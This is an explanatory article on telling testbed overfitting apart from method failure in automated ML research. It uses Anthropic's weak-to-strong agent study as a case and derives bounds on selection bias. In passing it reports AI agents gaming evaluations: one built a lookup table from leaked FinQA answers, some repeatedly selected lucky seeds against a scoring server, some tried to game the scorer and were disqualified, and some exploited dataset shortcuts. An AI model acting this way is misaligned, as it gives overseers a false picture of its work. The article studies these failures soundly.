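# Overfitting to a Testbed or a Method That Does Not Work: Telling Them Apart in Automated Research

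## What can it mean when a machine-found method fails outside its testbed?

Automated machine-learning research uses AI agents to find better ways of training and running AI models. The agent is usually a large language model with access to a computer. It proposes a change, for instance a new rule for filtering training data, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, not a person, picks the next action in at least one stage of the research.

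These agents work mostly on small models and public datasets, since large experiments cost too much to repeat hundreds of times. People then try the winning method on the model or data they care about, and sometimes the gain disappears. The agent may have overfitted, meaning that it tuned its method to the peculiarities of the small experiment, or the method may never have worked. There are other possible explanations, such as a bug in the larger system, and they call for different responses. An engineer who misdiagnoses the failure might discard a good method or spend a month debugging one that only ever won by luck.

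### The research loop and its data

In the basic loop, the agent proposes a method, implements it, trains a model with it, gets a score, and then revises or drops the method. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, finds this loop in systems that otherwise differ a good deal. In *AIRA2*, built at Meta (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a controlling program keeps a pool of earlier solutions with their scores. Whenever one of eight workers is free, the program picks a solution, favouring high scorers, and gives it to the worker to improve; about 15% of the time it gives the worker two to combine. The worker writes and debugs the code, the program scores the result, and the new solution joins the pool. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, prescribed much less. Nine copies of the AI model Claude searched for ways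 to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels, working in parallel, posting findings to a shared forum and choosing their own next steps.

The case for small models is that they take far less compute to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, if training data grows in step with model size, one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

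The model, data and metric on which the agent tries its candidates make up the *testbed*. The small model in it is a *proxy model*, a cheap stand-in for the one that matters. The *target setting* is the model, data and metric for which somebody finally wants the method. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition of a gain that fits all of these. Write ψ for a training recipe, which covers everything controllable about training (architecture, data, random seeds and so on), and y for the outcome. The effect of a change a is then

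τ(a; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, under that recipe. The effect belongs to a pair, the change and the recipe, so a method has no single "true gain" that it carries from place to place. A failed transfer is a clearly positive estimate of τ under the proxy recipe followed by an estimate near zero, or below it, under the target recipe. Both are estimates, and either can be wrong.

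How wrong the first one is likely to be depends on which examples produced it. The *search set* consists of the examples whose scores guide the agent from one attempt to the next. The *selection set* consists of separate examples that serve only to choose the final candidate once the search has ended. The *sealed test set* consists of examples whose scores neither the agent nor the selection step has seen. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their agents 80% of the labelled examples for training, scored every attempt on another 10%, and kept the last 10% for the final choice. The competition's test set stayed out of reach of both the agents and the controlling program. (They call the selection set a validation set, a name that other researchers often give to the search set.)

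Hiding a set's labels is not enough to keep it held out. Wen and colleagues removed all labels from the agents' workspace but allowed unlimited submissions to a scoring server. An agent can use the scores from such a server to tune its method to the scored examples, which effectively makes them a search set.

### The rival explanations

A high score may be mostly luck. Evaluation noise is the variation in a method's score that comes from random seeds, data splits or scoring errors. If an agent reports the best of many noisy scores, that score will be too high on average. This bias, called the selection effect, grows with the number of attempts because, as Akhbari points out, a longer search has more chances to find a candidate whose score overstates its quality. Adaptive overfitting is a separate problem, the loss of validity that comes from using earlier scores on the same examples to guide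 each attempt. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw the effect of noisy scores when they let agents choose their own data splits and report their own results. The system's average percentile against human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed, hidden splits, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. Choosing the final candidate on the search set worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen examples, so the researchers attribute the earlier stagnation to noise and doubt that the agents had overfitted the data.

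An artefact is a gain that comes from a flaw in the data, code or metric. On FinQA, a benchmark of questions about financial reports, one of the same system's agents downloaded the public repository, extracted the answers and built a lookup table. The table scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published result. There is no reason to expect it to help with questions it doesn't contain.

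A testbed-specific gain is real and repeatable, but it depends on something that the target setting lacks. Wen and colleagues took two methods that their agents had found on chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. One worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

The second experiment can also mislead. The engineers may have implemented the method badly in the target setting, as Wen and colleagues suspect they did in their own unsuccessful attempt on a production model. Or the experiment may be too weak to detect the effect. For example, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, compares a planner with the simpler rule of always adding the speech transcript. The planner was 3.0 points worse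 on 200 questions and 0.6 points better on 900. A rough calculation shows that this is unsurprising. If two methods are about equally accurate, but only one of them is right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, with 200 questions and 1.5 points with 900. An experiment with 200 questions therefore provides almost no evidence about a two-point gain.

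The last possibility is method failure, where a method has no useful effect even though it is implemented correctly and its premises hold. This is harder to document than the other explanations because researchers have to rule those out first. Lourie and colleagues come close to doing so for a method designed by humans. They tested three refinements to how researchers fit scaling laws, the curves that predict a large model's loss from small ones. Tuning each size and data budget separately cut the prediction error by half, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. Forcing two exponents in the formula to be equal made little difference, helping slightly on one set of models and hurting on another. The experiment could evidently detect improvements, since it picked up the first two, so the weak result for the third is hard to blame on the experiment.

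König and colleagues sort threats to a result into four types borrowed from the social sciences, and most of these explanations fit into them. Luck and weak experiments threaten *statistical* validity (whether the estimate is reliable). Artefacts mainly threaten *internal* validity (whether the claimed cause produced the effect). Testbed-specific gains are a problem of *external* validity (whether the effect holds under the recipe of interest). A faulty implementation threatens *construct* validity because the method tested in the target setting is no longer the one that won on the testbed. Method failure does not belong in the scheme because it is a correct negative result.

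### Why "overfitting or failure" is not a choice between two

If a method does nothing, on the testbed or anywhere else, its winning score can only come from luck, fitting to the search examples or artefacts. In that case, the agent overfitted (or cheated, or got lucky) and the method does not work, which are two descriptions of the same event. The alternative to method failure is a testbed-specific gain, where the method works but only under certain conditions. A reported gain can also have several sources. For example, a gain of 12 points might include three points from luck, four from leaked answers and five that are real but hold for only one family of models, and a bug in the target code could then hide any part that would have carried over.

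In a well-known case from reinforcement learning, the same results could reflect a real effect of limited reach or no useful effect at all. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, models from other families, improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations. First, the training algorithm may amplify a habit of code-style reasoning that Qwen already had, which would make the gain testbed-specific. Second, Qwen may already have been trained on the benchmark problems, which would make the gain an artefact. When given 60% of each problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. Third, the gain may depend on model strength, because similar gains have appeared outside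 the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) favours the second explanation, contamination, and adds that the prompt format had depressed Qwen's starting score, so part of the gain came from the model getting used to the format.

### From search score to target score, one step at a time

Moving a finished method straight from the search testbed to the target changes the examples, dataset, model and scale all at once. If the gain disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible, so it helps to introduce the changes one at a time. In image recognition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) similarly separates accuracy lost to years of tuning on one test set from accuracy lost to a shift in the data. The two losses are hard to distinguish in a single model, so the paper compares many models of different ages.

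Here are two invented cases. The numbers are gains in percentage points over the same baseline method, rerun at each step.

| Where the method is scored | What is new | Invented case A | Invented case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items | nothing: this is the search score | +12 | +12 |
| Sealed items | examples from the same source | +9 | +0.5 |
| New dataset | the source of the examples | +6 | 0 |
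| New model | a different model of similar size | +5 | 0 |
| New scale | a model of the target's size | +0.5 | 0 |

Both agents would have reported a 12-point gain, and neither method gives a useful gain at the target's size. In case A, the total loss of 11.5 points splits into 3 + 3 + 1 + 4.5. Only the first three points look like luck or fitting to the search examples. Nine points hold on examples that the search did not use, and most of that gain remains after a change of data and then of model. Calling this method overfitted to its testbed would be misleading, because it seems to have a real effect at small scale and the largest loss comes with the move to a large model.

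It is unclear why the gain was so small in the large run. The effect may fade as models grow, perhaps because a large model already does what the method taught the small one to do. The run may have had a bug or a badly chosen learning rate. It may also have been too noisy. If the uncertainty is plus or minus four points, then +0.5 is compatible with a gain of +4, which is most of the gain at the previous step. The sealed score could be misleading too, since sealing does not remove every artefact. Wen and colleagues found that on their mathematics data the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one, and a shortcut like that works as well on sealed examples from the same source as on the old ones. In case A, the +6 on a new dataset is evidence against such a shortcut, unless the new dataset has the same flaw.

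In case B, nearly all of the gain disappears at the first step, while the dataset, model and scale are still the same, so differences between the testbed and the target cannot explain the loss. The likely causes are the selection effect, fitting to the particular search examples, or an artefact confined to those examples, such as leaked labels. Rerunning the method on the old examples with fresh seeds would help to distinguish these, because a gain from lucky seeds would shrink and a gain from leaked labels would not. The three zeros below are very little evidence of failed transfer, because there was never an established gain to transfer.

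Even so, case B does not prove that the idea is worthless. A small sealed set could miss a true gain of two points. The agent's code might contain a mistake. The idea might also need a larger model than the testbed had. The zero gain at the new scale is evidence against that only if someone tuned the method properly there.

The result of the subtraction depends on the order of the steps, because a method may need a certain dataset and a certain model together, and only a design that crosses models with datasets can show this. Gains are also hard to compare across different baselines, because six points are easier to gain where the baseline scores 50% than where it scores 92%. Smaller experiments cannot replace the last step. König and colleagues stress that experiments on proxy models alone cannot establish whether results carry over to a larger scale.

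Some machine-found methods do pass the later steps. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger, though still fairly small, model by 11%. Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. The best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. That increase in scale is real, but much smaller than the gap between a 4-million-parameter proxy and a billion-parameter target.

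### The mirror error

A method can also fail in the testbed and work outside it. Multi-token prediction trains a language model to predict several upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words) at once instead of only the next one. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tests it on six models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters. On programming problems, the small models did worse than with ordinary training and the large ones did better. The researchers think this is a likely reason the field had overlooked the technique. An agent that tested only the small models would have dropped it. *KORMo* (2025), which presents an open Korean language model, found multi-token prediction about two points worse in a small-scale trial and preferred ordinary training. That was a reasonable choice for small models and limited data, and the paper restricts its conclusion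 to those conditions. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) reports a similar reversal, in which a tokenizer that reads symbols in groups of three harmed a model of 2.4 million parameters and helped one of 85 million.

In these cases the small experiment may be accurate about small models. A more mundane source of false rejections is tuning. Lourie and colleagues drew training settings at random and found that 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An agent that tries four random settings for a new method would therefore have about a 28% chance of hitting a good one on the smaller model and about 73% on the larger. If the baseline is already well tuned, a better method will often lose to it on the small model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight increase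 in the learning rate of a 125-million-parameter model reversed the ranking of two versions of a training dataset. The same sensitivity can also make a worse method appear better.

An agent can sometimes catch the error itself. On a task about magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, one of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents added a second prediction target and saw its score drop. It then read the logs, noticed that training had stopped after 15 minutes of an available nine hours while the loss was still falling, and tried again with a larger model and a longer run. The score jumped to a bronze-medal level, and later refinements brought it to gold. If the agent had reverted the change after the first run, the second target would have been logged as a bad idea. People discover false wins when they try the method elsewhere, but hardly anyone retries a method that an agent discarded.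 Often they could not check the attempt anyway, since only 38% of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

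## What happened when an agent-found training method was moved to a production model?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Wen and colleagues followed agent-found methods from the search to a production model, with two checks in between. The search went extremely well, but the production attempt gained only half a point, within the noise. The researchers had used a method other than the agents' winning one in production, although press accounts reported that the winning method had failed. The attempt is also weaker evidence about the method they did use than the result alone suggests.

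### Learning from a weaker teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test that directly yet, so they use a small model in place of the human supervisor. They train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples (with some mistakes), and then train a larger model on those labels. They hope the larger model already has much of the ability the task requires and will learn the intended task without copying the small model's errors.

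The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is that of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and "strong ceiling" is that of the same student trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In this example, one point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. If the teacher and the ceiling were five points apart, it would change the PGR by 0.2, so the same amount of noise in accuracy can have a small effect on the PGR for one dataset and a large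 effect for another.

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion, as the student. Each training run took less than two hours. They built three testbeds of two-answer questions: which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each testbed had ordinary test examples, similar to the training data, and out-of-distribution examples, which were deliberately different. The out-of-distribution examples came from separate public datasets for chat and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for mathematics. For code, they were harder problems from the same collection.

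Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. In a trial without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

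*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison". That seems right, because two people with a week and four existing methods do not show the best that human researchers could do, and the agents had the humans' code to start from.

### The checks before production

The score of 0.97 includes the out-of-distribution chat examples, so in a sense the agents' best method passed its first check, but the unlimited scoring described earlier covered those examples too. Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each round could preserve gains that came from luck on those test examples. Limiting submissions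 helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten for hundreds of hours of searching. Some agents also tried to game the scoring, and Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The out-of-distribution split had another weakness on mathematics and code, where the agents found shortcuts that used neither the teacher's labels nor the strong model's knowledge. One was the rule, mentioned earlier, of picking the most common answer to a mathematics problem. For code, the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty and collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. But an agent learned to group the programs by the model that had probably written them, and worked out which groups were more often correct.

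Methods that used such patterns also scored well on the out-of-distribution examples. The problems there were harder or came from another source, but the candidate solutions presumably came from a similar process, so popular answers were still likely to be right and good programmers were still likely to write correct code. Testing on out-of-distribution examples can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on them. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on chat, which they considered more resistant to such tricks, and kept mathematics and code for a later check.

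The rules for transferring the two chat methods described earlier allowed retuning settings but not adding or removing any part of a method, so nobody could add a shortcut designed for the new data. The method with the record score on chat reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the score of the best human-tuned method on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Retuning on the new data may have raised these scores somewhat by luck, but it is hard to see how it could have lifted a useless method to 0.94. The transfer results are therefore much better evidence for the first method than its 0.97 on chat.

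### Which method went to production

In the last step, the researchers moved the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a different set of chat comparisons. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data.

Accounts differ on which method the researchers moved to the production model. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it "the winning method", and Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, also describes it as the most effective method, under the label "Doesn't generalize". The technical post by Wen and colleagues calls it "one of" the top performers, identifies it as the EM posterior method, and gives its PGR on chat as 0.78. It also attributes the result to a signal that this method needs. The technical post is the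 better authority here, and the press wording probably comes from the summary. Anthropic adds that the researchers evaluated only one idea at production scale, so the record holder was never tried there and cannot be said to have failed.

The EM posterior method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies, and records how strongly the model leans towards one of them. This lean is the margin. The method then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's opinion. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its predictions go into a new estimate of the teacher's errors, and the cycle runs twice. (EM stands for expectation-maximisation,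 a standard way of alternating between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to them.)

The size of the strong model's margins determines how much the method changes the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A only a 10% chance, the odds for A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%, so the method overturns the teacher's label. If the strong model is nearly undecided and gives A a 48% chance, the probability is 68%, almost the same as the 70% from the teacher's label alone. With margins that small, the student is in effect learning from the teacher's original labels, and one would expect hardly any gain.

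Wen and colleagues report just this problem on the production data: the margins were too weak to correct many labels.

This was probably also the method that had failed on code. The researchers don't name the idea that failed there, but of the five methods they describe in detail, only the EM posterior relies heavily on the strong model's untrained, or "zero-shot", guesses. The others use the strong model's internal representations, the teacher's confidence, or how quickly the model learns each example. One piece of evidence against this identification is that Anthropic's summary calls the idea that failed on code the second-best, whereas another of the five methods scored 0.93 on chat, well above 0.78. This is not a strong objection, because the same summary seems to have got the ranking of the production method wrong.

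If the two are the same, the failure on code was a useful warning. It showed that the method depends on good zero-shot judgments, but not that Sonnet 4 would lack them. The obvious guess was that Sonnet 4 would have them, since larger models tend to answer better without training, and Burns and colleagues found that prompting improved drastically with model size. Still, the code result justified measuring the strong model's judgments on the production comparisons before training anything. Weak margins would have predicted a result close to zero. On code the method was harmful, which suggests a slightly different problem there, with judgments that were confident enough to overturn labels but wrong too often.

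### What could explain the half point

Luck probably inflated the EM posterior's score on chat, but it is unlikely to account for most of it, because the method's 0.78 is more than three times the human result. If the EM posterior is the same idea that failed on code, it also scored 0.75 on mathematics problems that were not used in the search. Wen and colleagues looked for another sign of overfitting, a steady growth in the complexity of the agents' methods, and found that complexity rose early and then levelled off while scores kept improving. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because picking the luckiest seed doesn't make a method more complex. A small run would have settled how much of the 0.78 was luck, by scoring the finished method once, with fresh seeds, on chat examples that the scoring server had never used.

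An artefact in the chat data is harder to exclude. Nothing in the description of the method looks like a shortcut, and the high score on mathematics (again, if it is the same method) makes it less plausible that a flaw specific to chat is the whole explanation. Still, the strong model might have been responding to something like reply length that happened to match people's preferences in all the public datasets. Sealed examples from those datasets would share the flaw, so testing for it would require running the Qwen models on new comparisons in which length, or any other suspected cue, no longer predicts the preferred reply.

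The production result is also weak evidence of method failure. A setting where the strong model's opinions are close to chance is not a fair test of a method that uses them to correct labels. The chat score counts against method failure, and the mathematics score would count against it more heavily, but the sealed chat run is missing here too. A PGR near the human baseline in that run would have made method failure the leading explanation, regardless of the Sonnet 4 result.

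It is unclear how small an improvement the production experiment could have detected, because Wen and colleagues place the gain within the noise but do not report how wide the noise was. They also report the gain in points, not as a PGR. A half-point gain would close a quarter of a two-point gap but only a fortieth of a twenty-point gap, and without the ceiling it is unclear how large the gap was. The gain also comes from the best configuration they tried, so it is, if anything, too high. The missing runs are repeats with different seeds, a Sonnet 4 model trained on correct labels to establish the ceiling, and a positive control using a method already known to work in that setting.

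A bug is also possible. The researchers rebuilt the method for a different infrastructure, and they write that the core idea carried over naturally "enough in principle". The most direct test would be to run the production version of the code on the original Qwen models and chat data. A result near 0.78 would make a coding error unlikely, while a result near 0.2 would mean the code needed fixing before anyone considered scale or data as explanations.

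The evidence fits a testbed-specific gain fairly well. The method needs informative zero-shot judgments. Qwen's judgments were informative on public chat data, but Sonnet 4's were not on production data, at least in the form in which the researchers asked for them. Production preferences may also simply be difficult. With plain training on weak labels, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on OpenAI's private ChatGPT comparisons, against about half on language tasks with their largest models. One of their improvements, which trains a chain of models of increasing size, helped on chess puzzles, helped a little on language tasks and did not help on the ChatGPT comparisons. Methods found by people can therefore transfer unevenly too.

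Burns and colleagues also conjecture that prompting results are a poorer guide to the future than training results, because a model may have seen the public tasks in some form during pretraining. That could help explain why Qwen's opinions were useful on public data. Wen and colleagues did make sure that a model could not solve their testbeds simply by recalling memorised pretraining data, but a model can benefit from having seen similar material without having memorised the answers.

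The model and the data changed together, so it is unclear which weakened the signal. Testing Sonnet 4 on the public chat data and the Qwen models on the production comparisons would have shown which. If the method had worked in the first test and failed in the second, the production data would probably be the cause. The opposite result would suggest a problem with Sonnet 4 or with how the researchers set it up. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets from the start. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used this approach, with better results on larger models.

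The researchers suspect "an elicitation failure on our part", meaning that Sonnet 4 can predict which replies people prefer but their prompt didn't bring that ability out. They only asked it to choose A or B with a single token. They did not let it reason first, or compare the probabilities it assigned to the replies themselves. This explanation is plausible, since it would be odd if a model of that size could barely predict which replies people like. But it is a guess, because they tried neither alternative. The version that worked on Qwen also relied on the relative probabilities of A and B, so the production attempt does not seem to have used a much cruder question than the original.

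The first test of the researchers' reading would require no training. One could prompt Sonnet 4 for its judgments in each of these ways and compare them with the human labels. If none of the ways produced accurate judgments, the method's premise would not hold on that data, and better elicitation of this kind would not help. If one did, the next step would be to rerun the whole method with it. A clear gain would support the researchers' reading, while another result near zero, in an experiment able to detect a gain, would suggest a bug or a problem with the method itself.

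Even a clear gain in the rerun would be evidence for a modified method, not the original, because letting the model reason first adds a component that the researchers' own rule for mathematics and code would have forbidden. The teacher might also contribute little to that gain. When the strong model's opinions are accurate and confident, Bayes' rule gives the teacher's labels little weight, so training the student on those opinions alone might work just as well. The rerun would need that simpler method as a comparison.

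## How much can searching alone raise a score?

Suppose an agent tries 700 methods, the number of experiments in Karpathy's two-day run, and each has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar test items. The agent scores every method on the same 1,000 items and reports the best. On average the winner will score about 74.5%, with the extra 4.5 points coming entirely from the selection effect.

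### The best of many noisy scores

The excess depends on how noisy each score is and how many scores there are. A method gets each item right or wrong, so the standard deviation of its score is σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. A single score is usually within three points of 70%. Among 700 scores, a few will be much further away, and the agent picks the highest.

An upper limit on the excess takes only a few lines to derive. Let ε₁, …, ε_K be the errors in the K scores, each roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let M be the largest. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the terms e^(tε₁), …, e^(tε_K), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tM) is at most K·e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[M]) is no larger than that average. Taking logarithms gives

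E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, which leaves

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

With 700 candidates, √(2 ln K) is 3.62, so the bound is 5.2 points. If the errors are independent, the average increase is about 3.14σ, or 4.5 points.

| Candidates | Expected excess (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 700 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

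Cutting the search from 700 candidates to about ten would halve the excess, as would increasing the test set to 4,000 items. The baseline method is not selected this way, so its score has no such bias, and the reported gain includes the whole excess. Finance has a rule of thumb based on the same quantity. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) explains that chance alone will produce a best result as large as the expected maximum, so a result of that size should not count as significant.

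The bound can also help diagnose a loss. In the invented case B, a 12-point gain fell to half a point on sealed items from the same source. On a testbed like this one, the best method from a fixed list would have an expected excess of 11.5 points only if the list had tens of trillions of entries. A loss that large after a few hundred attempts therefore suggests something other than plain selection, such as leaked labels or a search that used earlier scores to fit the items.

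Candidates usually differ in quality, which makes the excess smaller. If their true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the winner will score about 6.4 points above the average candidate, with half of that lead due to quality and half to luck. More generally, if true accuracies have standard deviation s, the share due to luck is σ²/(σ² + s²). The best-scoring candidate is probably a good one, but its true accuracy is probably lower than its score, an effect known as the winner's curse.

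Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that the bias changes direction when the winner becomes the standard for the next attempt. An agent that keeps a change only if it beats the current record compares it with an inflated score, so it will sometimes reject a real improvement. They prove that a test reusing the same items can still keep false upgrades rare, but the proof covers updates whose recipes were fixed before anyone saw the scores, so it doesn't apply to an agent that designs its next change from those scores.

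The excess is also smaller when the candidates are similar. Two versions of a method that differ in one setting will get mostly the same items wrong, so their scores are too high or too low together, and picking the better one gains little from luck. If the errors in every pair of scores have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 2.3 points in the example. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) report that the top 50 entries in a competition on the data-science site Kaggle tended to fail on the same examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this kind of similarity as one reason why real benchmarks show less overfitting than theory would suggest.

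Random seeds, by contrast, increase the expected excess. If retraining with a new seed moves the score by a standard deviation of one point, the total noise rises from 1.45 to 1.76 points and the expected excess from 4.5 to 5.5. A bigger test set does not reduce the noise from seeds. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better than others trained with the same method, but the method is no better, and the next training run will probably not do as well.

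### When earlier scores shape later attempts

So far the agent has had a fixed list of 700 methods, and Blum and Hardt give the standard guarantee for such a list. If someone chose k classifiers without looking at the n test items, the probability that at least one score is off from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 700 classifiers and 1,000 items, all 700 scores are within 7.2 points of the truth with at least 95% probability. This figure is larger than 5.2 because it covers every candidate at once and holds for any true accuracy. This bound scales as √(log k / n), so making the list ten times longer adds less than a point.

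This guarantee does not apply to research agents, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the worst-case error for such adaptive choices as growing with √(k / n), compared with √(log k / n) for a fixed list. With 700 attempts and 1,000 items, and ignoring constants, the adaptive rate is about ten times the fixed one. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), if the scores are plain averages, the number of test items has to grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions, but only with the logarithm of the number of fixed questions.

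Blum and Hardt show how to reach the worst case with random guesses. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin flips, no method can truly beat 50%.

1. Submit 700 sets of random answers and record each score.
2. Discard every set that scored 50% or less. About 350 remain.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the remaining sets.

The remaining sets score about 51.3% on average, so each of their answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A vote among 350 of them combines these small advantages and, by a normal approximation, will score about 68%, compared with about 55% for the best single set. On new questions the vote still scores 50%, because the scores gave information only about the old ones. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 scored labels, the public score likewise climbed while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed close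 to chance.

Only the last step of this attack depends on the scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to raise the score. An agent does something similar in ordinary practice when it tests many small changes and merges those that seem to help, since it also adds up small advantages, some of which are luck. Dwork and colleagues give an example closer to this practice, in which an analyst has n samples of d attributes, all of them pure noise. The analyst gives each attribute a plus or minus sign according to its average in the sample, then adds the attributes up with equal weights. The combined score averages √(2d/πn). For 700 attributes and 1,000 samples that is 0.67, where the true value is 0 and the noise in any one attribute's average is about 0.03.

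The rate changes so much partly because the guarantee has to cover every classifier the agent could reach, not only the ones it tries. For a fixed list, the guarantee multiplies a small probability of error by the number of classifiers on the list. An agent that sees its exact score on 1,000 items can get any of 1,001 scores after each attempt, and it might try a different classifier next depending on the score. After k attempts there are 1,001^k possible histories, and the guarantee has to cover the classifiers at the end of all of them. The ln k in the formula then becomes roughly k × ln 1,001, so the error grows with √k.

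The same reasoning gives a much tighter bound when the agent learns less from each attempt. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) considers an agent that learns only whether each new model beat the best so far. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the seventh can arise from about 14 million different histories, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 test items, the possible error is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

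The √(k / n) rate is a worst case that a normal search is unlikely to approach. Feldman and colleagues prove that overfitting becomes harder as the number of possible answers per item rises. Their best attack on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, inflated accuracy by about three points after 5,000 queries. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would do this by accident.

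### Choices that a count of experiments misses

A result can depend on more choices than there are experiments in the log. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, discuss researchers who run one analysis but would have run another if the data had looked different. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher might explain that men are more ideological, or if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one test and can honestly deny having searched for a result, but a false positive could have occurred in several ways.

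An agent might likewise look at its results, decide that the longest test items are too noisy, drop them, and run one final comparison. The log would show only that comparison, but with other scores the agent might have dropped the shortest items, or none, so the usual error rate for a single test understates the risk of a false positive. Agents need not stop looking at data, since Gelman and Loken regard refining a hypothesis in light of the data as good science. They add that the problem is small when effects are large and measurements precise. It is therefore a much greater concern for a one-point gain on 1,000 items than for a 20-point gain on 50,000.

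In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much such choices raise the false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect, allowed the researcher some common freedoms, and counted how often at least one analysis reached p < 0.05. Without these freedoms, the rate would be 5%. The middle column gives loose equivalents in machine learning, where the exact rates would differ.

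| What the researcher may choose | Rough equivalent for an agent | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | Either of two benchmarks, or their mean | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | Extra seeds after a near miss | 7.7% |
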